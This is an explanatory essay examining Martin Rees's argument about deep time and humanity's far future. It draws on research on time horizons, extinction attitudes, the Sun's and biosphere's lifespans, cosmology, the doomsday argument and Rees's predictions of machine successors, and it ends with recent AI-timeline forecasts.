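# Martin Rees on deep time and humanity's far future

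## The 2011 essay and how people picture the future

Deep time means spans of millions or billions of years, too long to grasp from human experience. Geologists and biologists mostly use the term for the past. The British cosmologist Martin Rees also uses it for the future, and thinks most people have never grasped how much future there is. Rees (2011) made this case in *Deep Time And The Far Future*, an essay of five short paragraphs for the website Edge, which each year asked a large group of scientists and writers one question and published their answers. The 2011 question was which scientific concept would improve everybody's "cognitive toolkit".

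Rees, born in 1942, spent most of his career at Cambridge, working on galaxies, quasars and the black holes that power them. He was Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025 and President of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010. He also writes about the dangers of this century, most famously in *Our Final Hour* (2003).

The idea of deep time comes from geology, though the phrase was coined much later by the American writer John McPhee in *Basin and Range* (1981), a book about the geology of the American West. In 1788 the geologist James Hutton took John Playfair to Siccar Point, on the Scottish coast, where gently sloping beds of rock lie across the worn edges of older beds that stand almost upright. The older beds had to form, tip over and erode before the younger ones could settle on top, and Hutton saw this as part of a cycle that had repeated many times. Playfair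 wrote afterwards that it made him giddy to look so far into "the abyss of time". The philosopher Schellenberg (2014) retells the story in *The end is not near* and asks why people who accept such a long past imagine such short futures.

Hutton and McPhee used the idea of deep time to look backwards, and Rees was using it to look ahead well before the Edge essay. In *The science of eternity*, Rees (2002) starts with how estimates of the Earth's age grew from the 6,000 years of Archbishop Ussher's chronology to 4.5 billion, then turns to the future of a universe that could last almost for ever. In August 2010 he told an audience at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, that humans may not even be at the halfway stage of evolution (Long Now, 2010). The Edge essay condenses that talk.

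### The argument, step by step

1. More time lies ahead than has passed. The Sun is less than halfway through its life, and the universe may carry on indefinitely after it.
2. Evolution has not stopped. The time remaining is enough for greater changes than those that led from single-celled organisms to humans.
3. Future change will run faster than Darwinian selection, meaning evolution by inherited variation and unequal survival, which Rees puts on a timescale of millions of years. Genetic modification and machine intelligence are quicker, and harsh conditions would force the pace for anyone who settled beyond the Earth.
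4. So humans are not the culmination of evolution. They came early, and what comes later may be posthuman: descendants or creations of humans, biological or machine, too changed to count as human.
5. Humans still have a special importance, as the first known species with the power to shape what evolves from it.

Rees grows more confident as the essay goes on. He first writes that it would be "equally plausible to surmise" that evolution has not reached its halfway stage, and a paragraph later humans are "surely" not the end of their branch. Plenty of time makes further evolution possible, but it doesn't guarantee that humans will have any part in it. If humans die out soon without successors, whatever evolves afterwards will come from another branch, at the old Darwinian speed, because the faster methods all depend on human technology. The fourth and fifth steps therefore depend on our survival,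 a condition Rees leaves unstated in the essay, though he knows it isn't assured. In the 2010 talk, according to Long Now, he put civilisation's chances of getting through this century intact at about 50-50.

There is also a gap between the five steps and the question Edge had asked, because all five could be true and known to everybody without anybody thinking any better. Rees opens by saying that we need to extend our time horizons (how far ahead a person or institution looks when judging or planning), but he never names a judgement that this would change. His diagnosis is that people have absorbed the deep past but not the deep future, and that most of them regard humans as the peak of evolution. The diagnosis and the remedy are both claims about psychology, and he cites no evidence for either.

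### How far ahead people look

When people hear the word "future", they think on average of a point 15 years away, and the median answer is only ten. Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006), in *Cognitive representations of the future*, got these figures from a web survey of 572 people in 24 countries. Respondents' ability to imagine the future went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years. Tonn and Conrad (2007), in *Thinking About the Future*, give more detail from the same survey. They asked people how clearly they could imagine each of ten time frames, from "up to one year" to "over 1000 years". People could picture the next two to five years clearly, but ten to twenty years ahead much less clearly.

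The sample was poor. The researchers emailed their own contacts and asked them to pass the link on, so three quarters of the respondents were American and nearly 45 percent had a postgraduate degree. Tonn and Conrad warn that such a sample cannot show how common a view is in any population. Still, highly educated acquaintances of people who study the future seem unlikely to have unusually short time horizons, and may well have longer ones than most people.

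Later surveys had similar results. The Institute for the Future's *Survey Finds Majority of Americans Don't Think about the Future* (2017) covered 2,818 adults recruited through Facebook and Twitter. Of these, 53 percent said they rarely or never think about anything 30 years away, and 27 percent said the same of five years. Milfont, Cuttance-Dunne and Ellis, in *Does episodic future thinking differ when considering the future*, asked 212 American adults in 2024 what time frame their everyday thoughts about the future refer to. The typical answer was one to five years. The subject made some difference, since seven of the 69 people randomly assigned to a question about the future of the natural environment instead picked the longest option, more than 30 years, compared with one person in each of the other two groups.

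So people do look only a short way ahead, as Rees supposes. But these surveys mostly cover how far ahead people usually think or can imagine, often in their own lives, while his complaint is about awareness. Somebody can know that the Sun has billions of years left and still spend the day thinking about next month. The time scales also differ, since the longest time frame that Tonn and Conrad offered begins at about one six-millionth of the time Rees says the Sun has left.

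Rees says that the immense spans of the past are "now part of common culture and understanding", with a joking exception for parts of Kansas and Alaska. Schellenberg makes much the same assumption. Most people may accept the figure of 4.5 billion years, but accepting it is much easier than grasping it. Playfair felt giddy even with the rocks in front of him and Hutton there to explain them. Milfont and colleagues describe a model of mental time travel as two cones, one for the past and one for the future, both widest near the present and narrowing with distance. If the model is roughly right and holds beyond personal memory, the deep past should be about as hard to imagine as the deep future. Fossils, museums and dates in schoolbooks let people know about the past without having to imagine it. The difference Rees noticed would then be in what people learn, and they would struggle to imagine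 far in either direction. Checking this would require asking the same people matching questions about the past and the future, which none of the surveys above does.

His other claim, that most people think of humans as the culmination of evolution, is plausible but is supported by just as little evidence. One result from Tonn and Conrad is slight evidence against it. On the whole, their respondents agreed that humankind's future will be radically different from today, with an average of 1.99 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 4 (strong disagreement). But they probably had technology and the climate in mind, and a person can expect enormous changes of that sort while assuming that the people living through them will be like us.

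### Does a reminder of the long future change anything?

The closest thing to a test of the remedy is *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), though the researchers wanted to find out how bad ordinary people think human extinction would be. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, but their experiments deal only with extinction.

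Schubert and his co-authors adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants read about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or between 80 percent dead and everybody dead. People who count deaths will choose the first difference, while those who think mainly of the future will choose the second, because humanity can recover from a disaster with survivors but not from extinction. Schubert's team describes people who choose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

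They assigned 1,251 British participants at random to five versions of the task. The control version was the one just described. In another, zebras died instead of humans, and in a third, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. Both changes should make immediate suffering weigh less in people's judgments. A "salience" version briefly reminded participants to consider long-term consequences and said that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after losing most of its members. The "utopia" version said that survivors or their descendants would live for a very long time in a world better than today's in every way. The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They gave only the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

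| Version | British sample | American sample | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share judging extinction uniquely bad, among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.*

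The reminder worked. It roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, in both countries, and it did so without any astronomy or even a number of years. This is the best evidence there is for Rees's remedy, and it's fairly good evidence that people neglect the long future unless somebody mentions it. (Two differences from control fell short of statistical significance: the one for sterility in the American sample, and the one for the very good future among people committed to reducing existential risk, most of whom found extinction uniquely bad already.)

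It also shows a weakness in his argument. About half the British participants and most of the Americans read the reminder and still thought the first 80 percent of deaths were the bigger step. Telling participants that the long future would also be a happy one raised the share who thought the final 20 percent were the bigger step by another 26 or 27 percentage points. Rees promises a long, diverse future with great qualitative change, but does not say whether posthuman lives would be good. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. A reader who grasps deep time but expects most of it to be miserable could reasonably become less worried about extinction.

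The reminder told participants in bold type what to bear in mind just before they answered, so some may simply have followed the prompt. Whether their new answer is better depends on whether Parfit was right, which the researchers leave open. They do report that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures a tendency to think a question over before answering, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is suggestive at most, since reflective people may differ from others in many ways.

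Judgements of this kind also don't reliably turn into priorities. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues for society. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which they thought preventing it should become society's top priority from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But when they divided resources between preventing extinction and ordinary issues, they favoured prevention no more than the control group did. The team also gave part of another sample a 10 to 15 minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by stakes, and this didn't change priorities either. Neither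 exercise covered how long the future might be, so a lesson in deep time might do better, but it would be rash to count on that after two failures.

### Concern for people centuries away

People think society should plan much further ahead than they can imagine, so their failure to imagine the far future is weak evidence that they don't care about it. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, asked Americans how many future generations, at 25 years each, society should keep in mind when it makes collective decisions. Most participants averaged about nine generations, or 225 years. Around a fifth, whose concern doesn't fade with distance in time, averaged about 19. It is a bit odd that people who can barely picture 2045 want society to plan for the 2200s, but Tonn and Conrad's respondents had also supported active planning for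 most time frames out to over 100 years.

Law's team also managed to extend how far into the future people's concern reached. Participants imagined picking up broken glass from a trail so that nobody would get hurt, then read and wrote about arguments that future people matter and that present choices affect them. Concern extended about 250 years in the untreated group and 1,000 in the treated group. The fourfold difference exaggerates the change, since the two groups differed by only about a third of a standard deviation on most of the team's measures. Concern for people alive now also rose, which is evidence against the worry that caring about the far future must come at their expense. Syropoulos (2025), in *We asked over 8,700 people in 6 countries*, reports that brief exercises can widen moral concern outside the United States too.

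Vividness may be part of the reason. According to *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, people feel less empathy for future suffering, even when they judge that it will hurt just as much, and the gap shrinks when they imagine the suffering vividly. Six billion years is much harder to picture than broken glass on a path, so an exercise on the scale Rees recommends may be a poor way to encourage the attitude he wants.

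Some of the apparent indifference may also come from people underestimating how much others care. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, surveyed two groups of about 500 people. The first group reported at least some moral concern for 28 generations on average, or about 700 years. The second group, asked to guess the average American's answer, guessed 21 generations on average. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 generations on a scale from 0 to 50. Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives*, found the same kind of error about institutions to protect future generations. Supporters of both parties favour them, but Americans vastly underestimate how many of their peers do. If many people care about the far future but don't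 say so, Rees may be right that it has no place in the common culture but wrong to conclude that people don't care about it.

All of these scales end long before deep time begins. Fifty generations is 1,250 years, and the longest range Law's team tried, in two supplementary studies, was 100 generations, or 2,500 years. On the 50-generation scale, a person who cares about everyone who will ever live gets the same score as a person whose concern stops at the year 3300. The questions are also about future people. Rees expects any creatures who watch the Sun die to be as different from us as we are from bacteria, so concern for great-grandchildren may not extend to them. A claim about everybody's cognitive toolkit also needs a test in which people learn how much time lies ahead and then face a decision that could turn out well or badly, and none of these experiments included one.

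## The time that lies ahead and whether humanity is early

Rees says the Sun is 4.5 billion years old and has 6 billion years of fuel left, which is close to published estimates. In *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*, Schröder and Smith (2008) put its present age at 4.58 billion years. In their model, it stays on the main sequence, the stable stage when a star burns hydrogen in its core, until it is about 10 billion years old, which leaves 5.4 billion years. *The evolution and delivery of rocky extra-solar materials to white dwarfs* (2024) puts the remaining time at 6.5 billion years. By either estimate, the Sun is a little under halfway through this stage. The Sun then swells into a red giant and reaches its greatest size 7.6 billion years from now, when it will be 256 times as wide and 2,700 times as bright as it is today.

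Rees also writes that the dying Sun will engulf the inner planets. The Earth may escape, although Schröder and Smith thought it would not. As a giant, the Sun will lose about a third of its mass, which weakens its pull and widens the Earth's orbit, while the tides the Earth raises on the Sun pull the planet back inwards. Esseldeurs, Mathis and Decin (2026), in *The fate of Earth during the Sun's giant phases*, recalculated these tides and found them weaker than earlier models assumed. The Sun will still engulf Mercury and Venus, but the Earth will probably escape, depending on how much mass the Sun loses late in its life. This makes little difference to Rees's argument, since nothing could live on the Earth's surface by then.

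His suggestion that we are "not even at the halfway stage" is harder to check, because he doesn't say halfway through what.

| Clock | Years elapsed | Years remaining | Share elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's stable life | 4.6 billion | 5.4 to 6.5 billion | 41–46% |
| Life of any kind on Earth | about 4 billion | up to 2.8 billion, for microbes | about 60% or more |
| Complex life on Earth | almost 1 billion | roughly 1 to 1.9 billion | a third to a half |
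| Star formation | almost 14 billion | tens of billions, perhaps a trillion | 20% or less |
| The longest-lived stars | almost 14 billion | about 10 trillion | about 0.1% |

### Why life on Earth has less time than the Sun

The Sun brightens as it ages and will be about 10 percent brighter in a billion years. So far a slow chemical cycle has helped to keep the Earth's temperature in bounds. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain and reacts with silicate rock, a process called weathering. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where they end up as carbonate on the sea floor, and volcanoes eventually return the carbon dioxide to the air. Warmth speeds up weathering, so a brighter Sun means less carbon dioxide and a weaker greenhouse effect. But plants need carbon dioxide. On the traditional estimate, most stop growing at around 150 parts per million, though some can still grow at 10 or fewer because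 they use a more efficient kind of photosynthesis, called C4. These include maize and sugar cane.

Estimates of how long photosynthetic life can survive on Earth have grown a lot. In 1982, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that it had only 100 million years left, according to the history in Haqq-Misra and Wolf's *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026). Ten years later, Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised the estimate to 900 million years by including C4 plants.

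Animals also need oxygen. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, ran a model of the Earth's chemistry and climate about 400,000 times with different settings, kept the 4,787 runs that produced an atmosphere similar to today's, and continued those into the future. Oxygen stayed above 1 percent of its present level for another 1.08 billion years on average, give or take 0.14 billion. It stayed above 10 percent for almost as long, so the final collapse is quick. When they held the Sun's brightness constant, the long-term decline disappeared.

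Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, are more hopeful about plants. Recent data suggest that weathering depends less on temperature than most earlier models assumed. If so, carbon dioxide may fall more slowly and even recover for a while, and land plants may last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until heat kills them. The upper figure assumes that plants can survive at 65°C. The evidence for this is a grass from geothermal areas whose roots can survive that temperature for ten hours a day for weeks, provided the grass hosts a certain fungus infected with a certain virus. With the usual limit of 50°C, plants die out a few hundred million years sooner.

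Haqq-Misra and Wolf then used a three-dimensional climate model to work out the two extreme cases. If weathering keeps the temperature steady, carbon dioxide falls below 10 parts per million in 1.35 billion years, though cacti and some water plants might survive until 1.84 billion. If carbon dioxide stays at today's level instead, the average temperature climbs from 15°C to 36°C in 1.5 billion years, and the last land plants overheat at 1.87 billion. The Earth may start to lose its oceans before then. Model estimates range from 1.1 to 2.2 billion years from now.

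Neither of these later studies models the loss of oxygen, so they don't refute Ozaki and Reinhard. A model with weaker weathering might well keep the air breathable for longer, because a shortage of carbon dioxide is one of the main causes of the collapse. But when Ozaki and Reinhard removed land plants from their model, oxygen lasted almost as long, 1.04 billion years, so the survival of land plants doesn't guarantee breathable air, and animals may die out long before the plants do.

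All this matters for Rees's comparison with past evolution. The path from single-celled organisms to humans took about four billion years, and the Earth probably has less than half that left for plants and animals. His case isn't hopeless even here. In his 2002 essay Rees puts the whole history of complex life at almost a billion years, so another billion could still bring a great deal of change. But for life on Earth as a whole, at the old Darwinian pace, the halfway point has probably passed. Rees needs life to leave the Earth or evolution to become much faster, and he expects both. (Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention a further possibility, that a future civilisation shades the Earth or moves it to a wider orbit.)

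### The fate of the universe

Once life has left the Sun behind, the supply of stars limits how long it can last. In an essay for Prospect, Rees describes the standard forecast, in which dark energy, the unexplained cause of the accelerating expansion of space, carries other galaxies out of view. After 100 billion years, only the merged remains of our own galaxy and its neighbours are visible. Loeb, Batista and Sloan estimate in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time* (2016) that in 56 billion years stars will form at less than a hundred-thousandth of today's rate. The smallest stars, with 8 percent of the Sun's mass, can burn for 10 trillion years.

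This forecast assumes that dark energy stays constant, which looks less certain than it did in 2011. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey in Arizona, published results suggesting that dark energy is weakening. The weakening seems to have begun about 4.5 billion years ago, but the signal falls short of the standard physicists set for a discovery, according to Space Daily's *We tend to think dark energy has always pushed the universe outward* (2026). The signal also appears only when researchers combine DESI's map with other data, and a 2026 result has shifted part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy, as Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) explains.

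Other results from 2026 suggest that dark energy may be changing. In September, a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars added to the evidence (Lea, 2026, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*). In November, the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey didn't quite fit the standard theory either (Quanta Magazine, 2026, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*). Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently from what theory predicts. He also mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and everything will collapse in a "Big Crunch".

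Fading dark energy would not be enough to make the universe collapse. If it faded to nothing, the universe would probably keep expanding, only more slowly. A collapse would need something to pull space back together. Still, Rees was wise to write that few cosmologists would "lay firm odds" on anything beyond a few tens of billions of years. The last row of the table lies far outside that range. His main claim, that more time lies ahead than has passed, is safer because it requires the universe to last only another 14 billion years.

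### The doomsday argument

Humanity may not last as long as the universe. If humans go on for billions of years, people alive today are among the very first who will ever live. According to the doomsday argument, we should not expect to be so unusually early, so humanity's future is probably not vastly longer than its past. The argument doesn't rely on any specific danger. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s, the philosopher John Leslie was the first to publish it, in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993.

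Gott's version uses only the species' current age, T. Let r be the fraction of the species' total lifetime that has already passed. If we are observing at a random moment in that lifetime, r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so there is a 95 percent chance that it lies between 0.025 and 0.975. The time remaining is T(1 − r)/r, which lies between T/39 and 39T for that range of r. For a species 300,000 years old, this is between about 7,700 years and 11.7 million years. The chance of lasting at least another Y years is T/(T + Y), so our chance of surviving for the Sun's remaining 6 billion years is about one in 20,000.

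Gott's formula is weak because it leaves out everything else we know. For example, it gives a week-old baby a 97.5 percent chance of dying within 39 weeks. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* reports a gradual consensus that Gott's version is inferior to Carter and Leslie's. Their version starts from the odds a person already accepts and adjusts them for birth rank, which is the person's place in the order of all human births.

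Suppose about 100 billion people have been born so far, and the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you are equally likely to be any of the people who ever live, your birth rank is 1,000 times as probable under the smaller total. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the smaller total are then multiplied by 1,000. Someone who began with even odds should now give the long future a chance of about 0.1 percent, and someone who began 99.9 percent sure of it should drop to about 50 percent. A long future is still possible under this argument, but believing in one requires very strong evidence.

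Rees discusses the doomsday argument in a chapter of *Our Final Hour*, "The Doomsday Philosophers". He leaves it out of the Edge essay, although it is the most direct challenge to his picture of humans as an early species.

One reply concerns which minds to count. The argument relies on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your "reference class". There is no agreed way to choose that class. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that our descendants might settle the galaxy only after they had put computers in their brains. If such people fall outside the class, the argument may not count against their existence. This would fit Rees's view rather well, since the argument would then predict an end to humans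 but leave open a vast posthuman future. If posthumans do count, however, their numbers make our own position even stranger.

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the argument with a comparison to latitude. You could rank everybody by how far north they were born and use your own rank to estimate the population of your country, or of the whole world. The estimates differ because the populations differ, and nobody thinks this makes them worthless. That seems right, but it doesn't show which population matters if the question is whether our successors will flourish.

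The other main reply is the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence that many observers exist. Olum (2000) defends it in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. A future with 1,000 times as many people offers 1,000 times as many chances for you to exist, so the assumption raises its odds by a factor of 1,000. Your birth rank then lowers them by the same factor, which leaves you with the odds you started with. But if the assumption holds in general, a philosopher could be almost certain that the universe is enormous without any astronomical evidence, because enormous universes contain more observers. Bostrom rejects the assumption for this reason.

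*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar cancellation from a different starting point. For a particular person, Alice, with a known birth rank, the chance that someone with all her characteristics is born at that rank is the same however many people come later. Her rank therefore rules out any total number of people smaller than that rank, but doesn't change the relative odds of the larger totals.

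The doomsday argument depends on treating ourselves as a random draw from all humans who will ever live, and philosophers still disagree about when we may do that. The argument is not a good reason to give up a well-supported forecast, but Rees has no such forecast for humanity. He can point only to the great deal of time available. Humans may have "emerged early in cosmic history" whatever happens next, but whether we are early in the history of our own lineage depends on how long it lasts.

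### How early the Earth formed

Humans appeared late in the Earth's habitable period. Graham and colleagues start that period 4.4 billion years ago, so even with their longest estimate of the time remaining, about 70 percent of it had passed before we appeared. Carter's explanation was that if intelligence requires n very unlikely steps, then on the few planets where all of them happen, the last comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. The number of steps is then roughly the time elapsed divided by the time remaining. One billion years remaining gives four or five steps, and 1.86 billion gives two or three. If there were fewer steps, intelligent life might be less rare elsewhere than some people have argued, although even one sufficiently unlikely step could make it extremely rare.

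In *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, Behroozi and Peeples (2015) combined the history of star formation with estimates of how often stars have Earth-like planets. They found that the Earth formed after 80 percent of the Earth-like planets that exist now, but before at least 92 percent of those that will ever exist. When the Earth formed, 8 percent of the gas available around galaxies had turned into stars, and they assume that the rest eventually will. If present trends continue, most of these new planets will form between 100 billion and a trillion years from now, well beyond the point where Rees says the odds become uncertain.

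Their definition of "Earth-like" is also loose, since it would include Venus and Mars. In *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024) count some 10^20 Earth-like planets so far but only about 10^18 habitable ones.

Behroozi and Peeples argue that there is at most an 8 percent chance that ours is the only civilisation the universe will ever have, because a single civilisation would be unlikely to appear on a planet that formed as early as Earth. Part of this result comes from their starting assumption, which weights each possible number of civilisations N by 1/N. Over the range they consider, from 1 to 1,000, this weighting alone makes the chance that we are the only one about 13 percent. The result concerns whether other civilisations ever exist, and it is no evidence that humans or their descendants will last, because a planet that forms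 early can also lose its inhabitants early.

Loeb, Batista and Sloan get a more extreme result because they include the smallest stars, which are common and very long-lived. If planets around these stars are as suitable for life as ours, life is most likely to exist about ten trillion years from now, and the chance of our existing this early is around 0.1 percent. If only stars much like the Sun can support life, the most likely time is now. They leave open whether we are early or planets around small stars are unsuitable for life, perhaps because violent flares strip them of air. Observations could help answer this question, unlike most questions about the far future. Life around Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun and only 12 percent of its mass, would suggest that we are early.

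## Posthuman evolution and machine successors

Natural selection is slow because useful mutations arise by chance, and each one spreads only as fast as its carriers outbreed others. Rees expects people to skip both steps by choosing the changes they want and making them directly. In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Society, Rees (2019) calls this secular "intelligent design", applying the creationist phrase to human designers. He thinks it could do in centuries what takes Darwinian evolution thousands of centuries.

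If redesign is and remains about a thousand times as fast as natural evolution, changes as great as those of the past four billion years could take four million years. The Earth will stay habitable for plants and animals for well over that time, so the limit on its habitability would no longer be a problem for Rees's argument.

Deliberate choice has already changed other species quickly. Dog breeders produced most modern breeds in about two centuries just by deciding which animals mated. But dogs can breed at a year or two old, so the same method would be far slower in humans, quite apart from the ethics. Rees relies on newer genetic methods. He thinks that by the middle of this century biologists may know which combinations of genes produce the key characteristics of humans and animals, and may be able to synthesise genomes to match.

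Rees notes that we still feel an affinity with artists who lived thousands of years ago, but says we can have "zero confidence" that the dominant intelligences of a few centuries from now will have any emotional resonance with us. The economist Robin Hanson disagrees in Overcoming Bias' *On the Future by Rees*, a review of Rees's 2018 book *On the Future*, which contains the same passage. Hanson argues that minds and societies have great inertia because at every step people have reason to adopt the changes that fit best with what already exists. That seems right for parents choosing genes for children who will grow up among ordinary people, but it has less force in a place with hardly any ordinary people, which is where Rees thinks posthuman evolution will start.

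### The settlers on Mars

In the 2019 lecture, Rees says that thrill-seekers may have set up bases on Mars or on asteroids by 2100, some of them travelling on one-way tickets. In *Curtains For Us All?*, a talk for Edge, Rees (2017) argues that they would alter themselves sooner than anybody on Earth, because human bodies are so badly suited to Mars and Earth's regulators could not reach them. He expects governments on Earth to restrict genetic modification and cyborg technology, which joins bodies to machines. So the posthuman era will probably start on Mars, and the settlers could become a new species within a few centuries.

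Some might then turn into fully inorganic intelligences. These would need no air, might prefer zero gravity and would be nearly immortal, so Rees expects them to develop in deep space and not on Mars. The change from settler to machine is the least explained step in his account. He asks whether a brain downloaded into a machine would still be "you", and allows that the transition may be impossible, since our senses and our contact with the physical world may be essential to what we are. If a download is only a copy, the settlers will have built machines and died rather than become machines themselves.

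Rees calls it a "dangerous delusion" to think that space offers an escape from the Earth's problems, and disagrees on this with Elon Musk and the late Stephen Hawking. He says that nowhere else in the solar system is even as pleasant as the Antarctic or the top of Everest, and that dealing with climate change is a "doddle" compared with making Mars habitable. In UK Parliament's *Astronomer Royal Lord Rees of Ludlow* (2024), he says that robots can now do the things that needed humans 50 years ago, so the case for sending people is getting weaker. He would not spend public money on human spaceflight and would leave it to adventurers with private backing.

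It is hard to see how a few dozen adventurers could redesign human beings. The work would take laboratories, specialists and years of tests, and they would have little of any of these. They would also depend on supplies from Earth, perhaps for generations, and whoever sends the supplies can attach conditions. Hanson adds on Overcoming Bias that most economic activity will stay on Earth for a long time, because people and firms gain from being near one another. He argues that enhancements would give a great competitive advantage on Earth too, and sees no reason for regulation to differ much between Earth and space. He suspects Rees of trying to reassure readers who plan to stay at home. Hanson's argument seems stronger, because a settlement would need a large population and its own industry to ignore Earth's laws, and Rees, who rules out mass emigration, doesn't explain where it would get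 them.

### What Darwin predicted

A small settlement in a deadly place could easily die out, and Darwin thought that most species eventually do. In the 2011 essay, Rees quotes him as realising that "No living species will preserve its unaltered likeness into a distant futurity". This slightly misquotes the last chapter of *On the Origin of Species*, though the meaning is much the same. In all six editions that Darwin Online compares, Darwin infers that "not one living species will transmit its unaltered likeness to a distant futurity".

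Rees uses the quotation to support the idea that humans have "special promise for diverse evolution", but Darwin's next sentence is less helpful to him. In it, Darwin warns that "of the species now living very few will transmit progeny of any kind" to the far future. He based this on the way living things fall into groups, which showed him that most species of each genus, and every species of many genera, had left no descendants.

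Darwin expected common and widespread species from the larger and dominant groups to prevail. Humans are common and widespread, but they are the last surviving species of their genus, so his rule doesn't clearly favour them.

Darwin turns hopeful a few lines later. He writes that because no cataclysm has ever desolated the whole world, we may look forward with some confidence to a secure future "of equally inappreciable length", which he changed to "great length" in the 1872 edition. But this security belongs to life as a whole, which can continue without us. The passage also gives reason to doubt Rees's remark that the future extends far further than Darwin envisioned, since Darwin set no limit on it.

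### From several routes to one

In 2011, Rees wrote of posthuman evolution as "organic or inorganic" and named both genetic modification and machine intelligence as possibilities. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) predicted that humans and all they have thought will be "a transient and primitive precursor" of a machine-dominated culture. He was answering Edge's annual question, which was about machines that think, so some of the change from 2011 may be one of emphasis. In the 2017 talk he still mentioned successors "genetically engineered from us", though he thought electronic ones more likely.

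Rees's main argument is that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of "wet" organic brains, and that we may already be close to those limits. Silicon computers have no such limits, he argues, so they could develop as dramatically as life did between single-celled organisms and humans. He gives no figures for these claims.

The comparison is broadly right. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and its fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres per second. Signals in a computer travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, and its owners can add more chips and more power. But computers have limits too. Chips overheat, signals take time to cross a very large machine, and erasing each bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. In a series for the WorldPost, Rees writes more carefully that "fewer limits" constrain computers, and his argument needs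 only this weaker claim. *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, which he wrote with the astrophysicist Mario Livio for Scientific American, returns to the stronger wording.

His title claims more than his argument supports. Limits on an unaided brain need not apply to one enlarged by genetic modification or connected to a computer by cyborg technology, and Rees expects people to use both technologies. Organic minds also would not have to disappear if machines did nearly all the thinking. Bacteria have lived alongside cleverer organisms for hundreds of millions of years and still vastly outnumber them. At most, the argument shows that machines will, in Rees's word, "swamp" the thinking of human-type brains.

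Rees and Livio apply the same reasoning to other planets. Technological civilisation on Earth is a few thousand years old at most, and machines might then dominate for billions of years, so astronomers would be very lucky to find an alien civilisation still in its organic phase. This seems to make the lack of alien signals harder to explain, because machines that last for billions of years have ample time to cross the galaxy. Rees and Livio reply that posthuman evolution will not involve natural selection, so the machines need not be aggressive or expansionist and may lead "quiet, contemplative lives".

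That is doubtful, because selection acts on anything that makes varying copies of itself, whether or not somebody designed it. Machines that spread would soon outnumber machines that stayed put and thought. Hanson is sceptical of quiet aliens for a similar reason. Every long-lived machine civilisation would also have to be quiet, since a single exception could fill the galaxy.

### How soon

Rees gives ranges instead of dates. In 2015 he wrote that cautious people expected the transformation to take centuries rather than decades. In the WorldPost series he wrote that the wait for human-level AI may be "decades or it may be centuries", and in the article with Livio that inorganic intelligence may overtake us in only one or two more centuries.

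Some forecasters now expect it far sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluator METR that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

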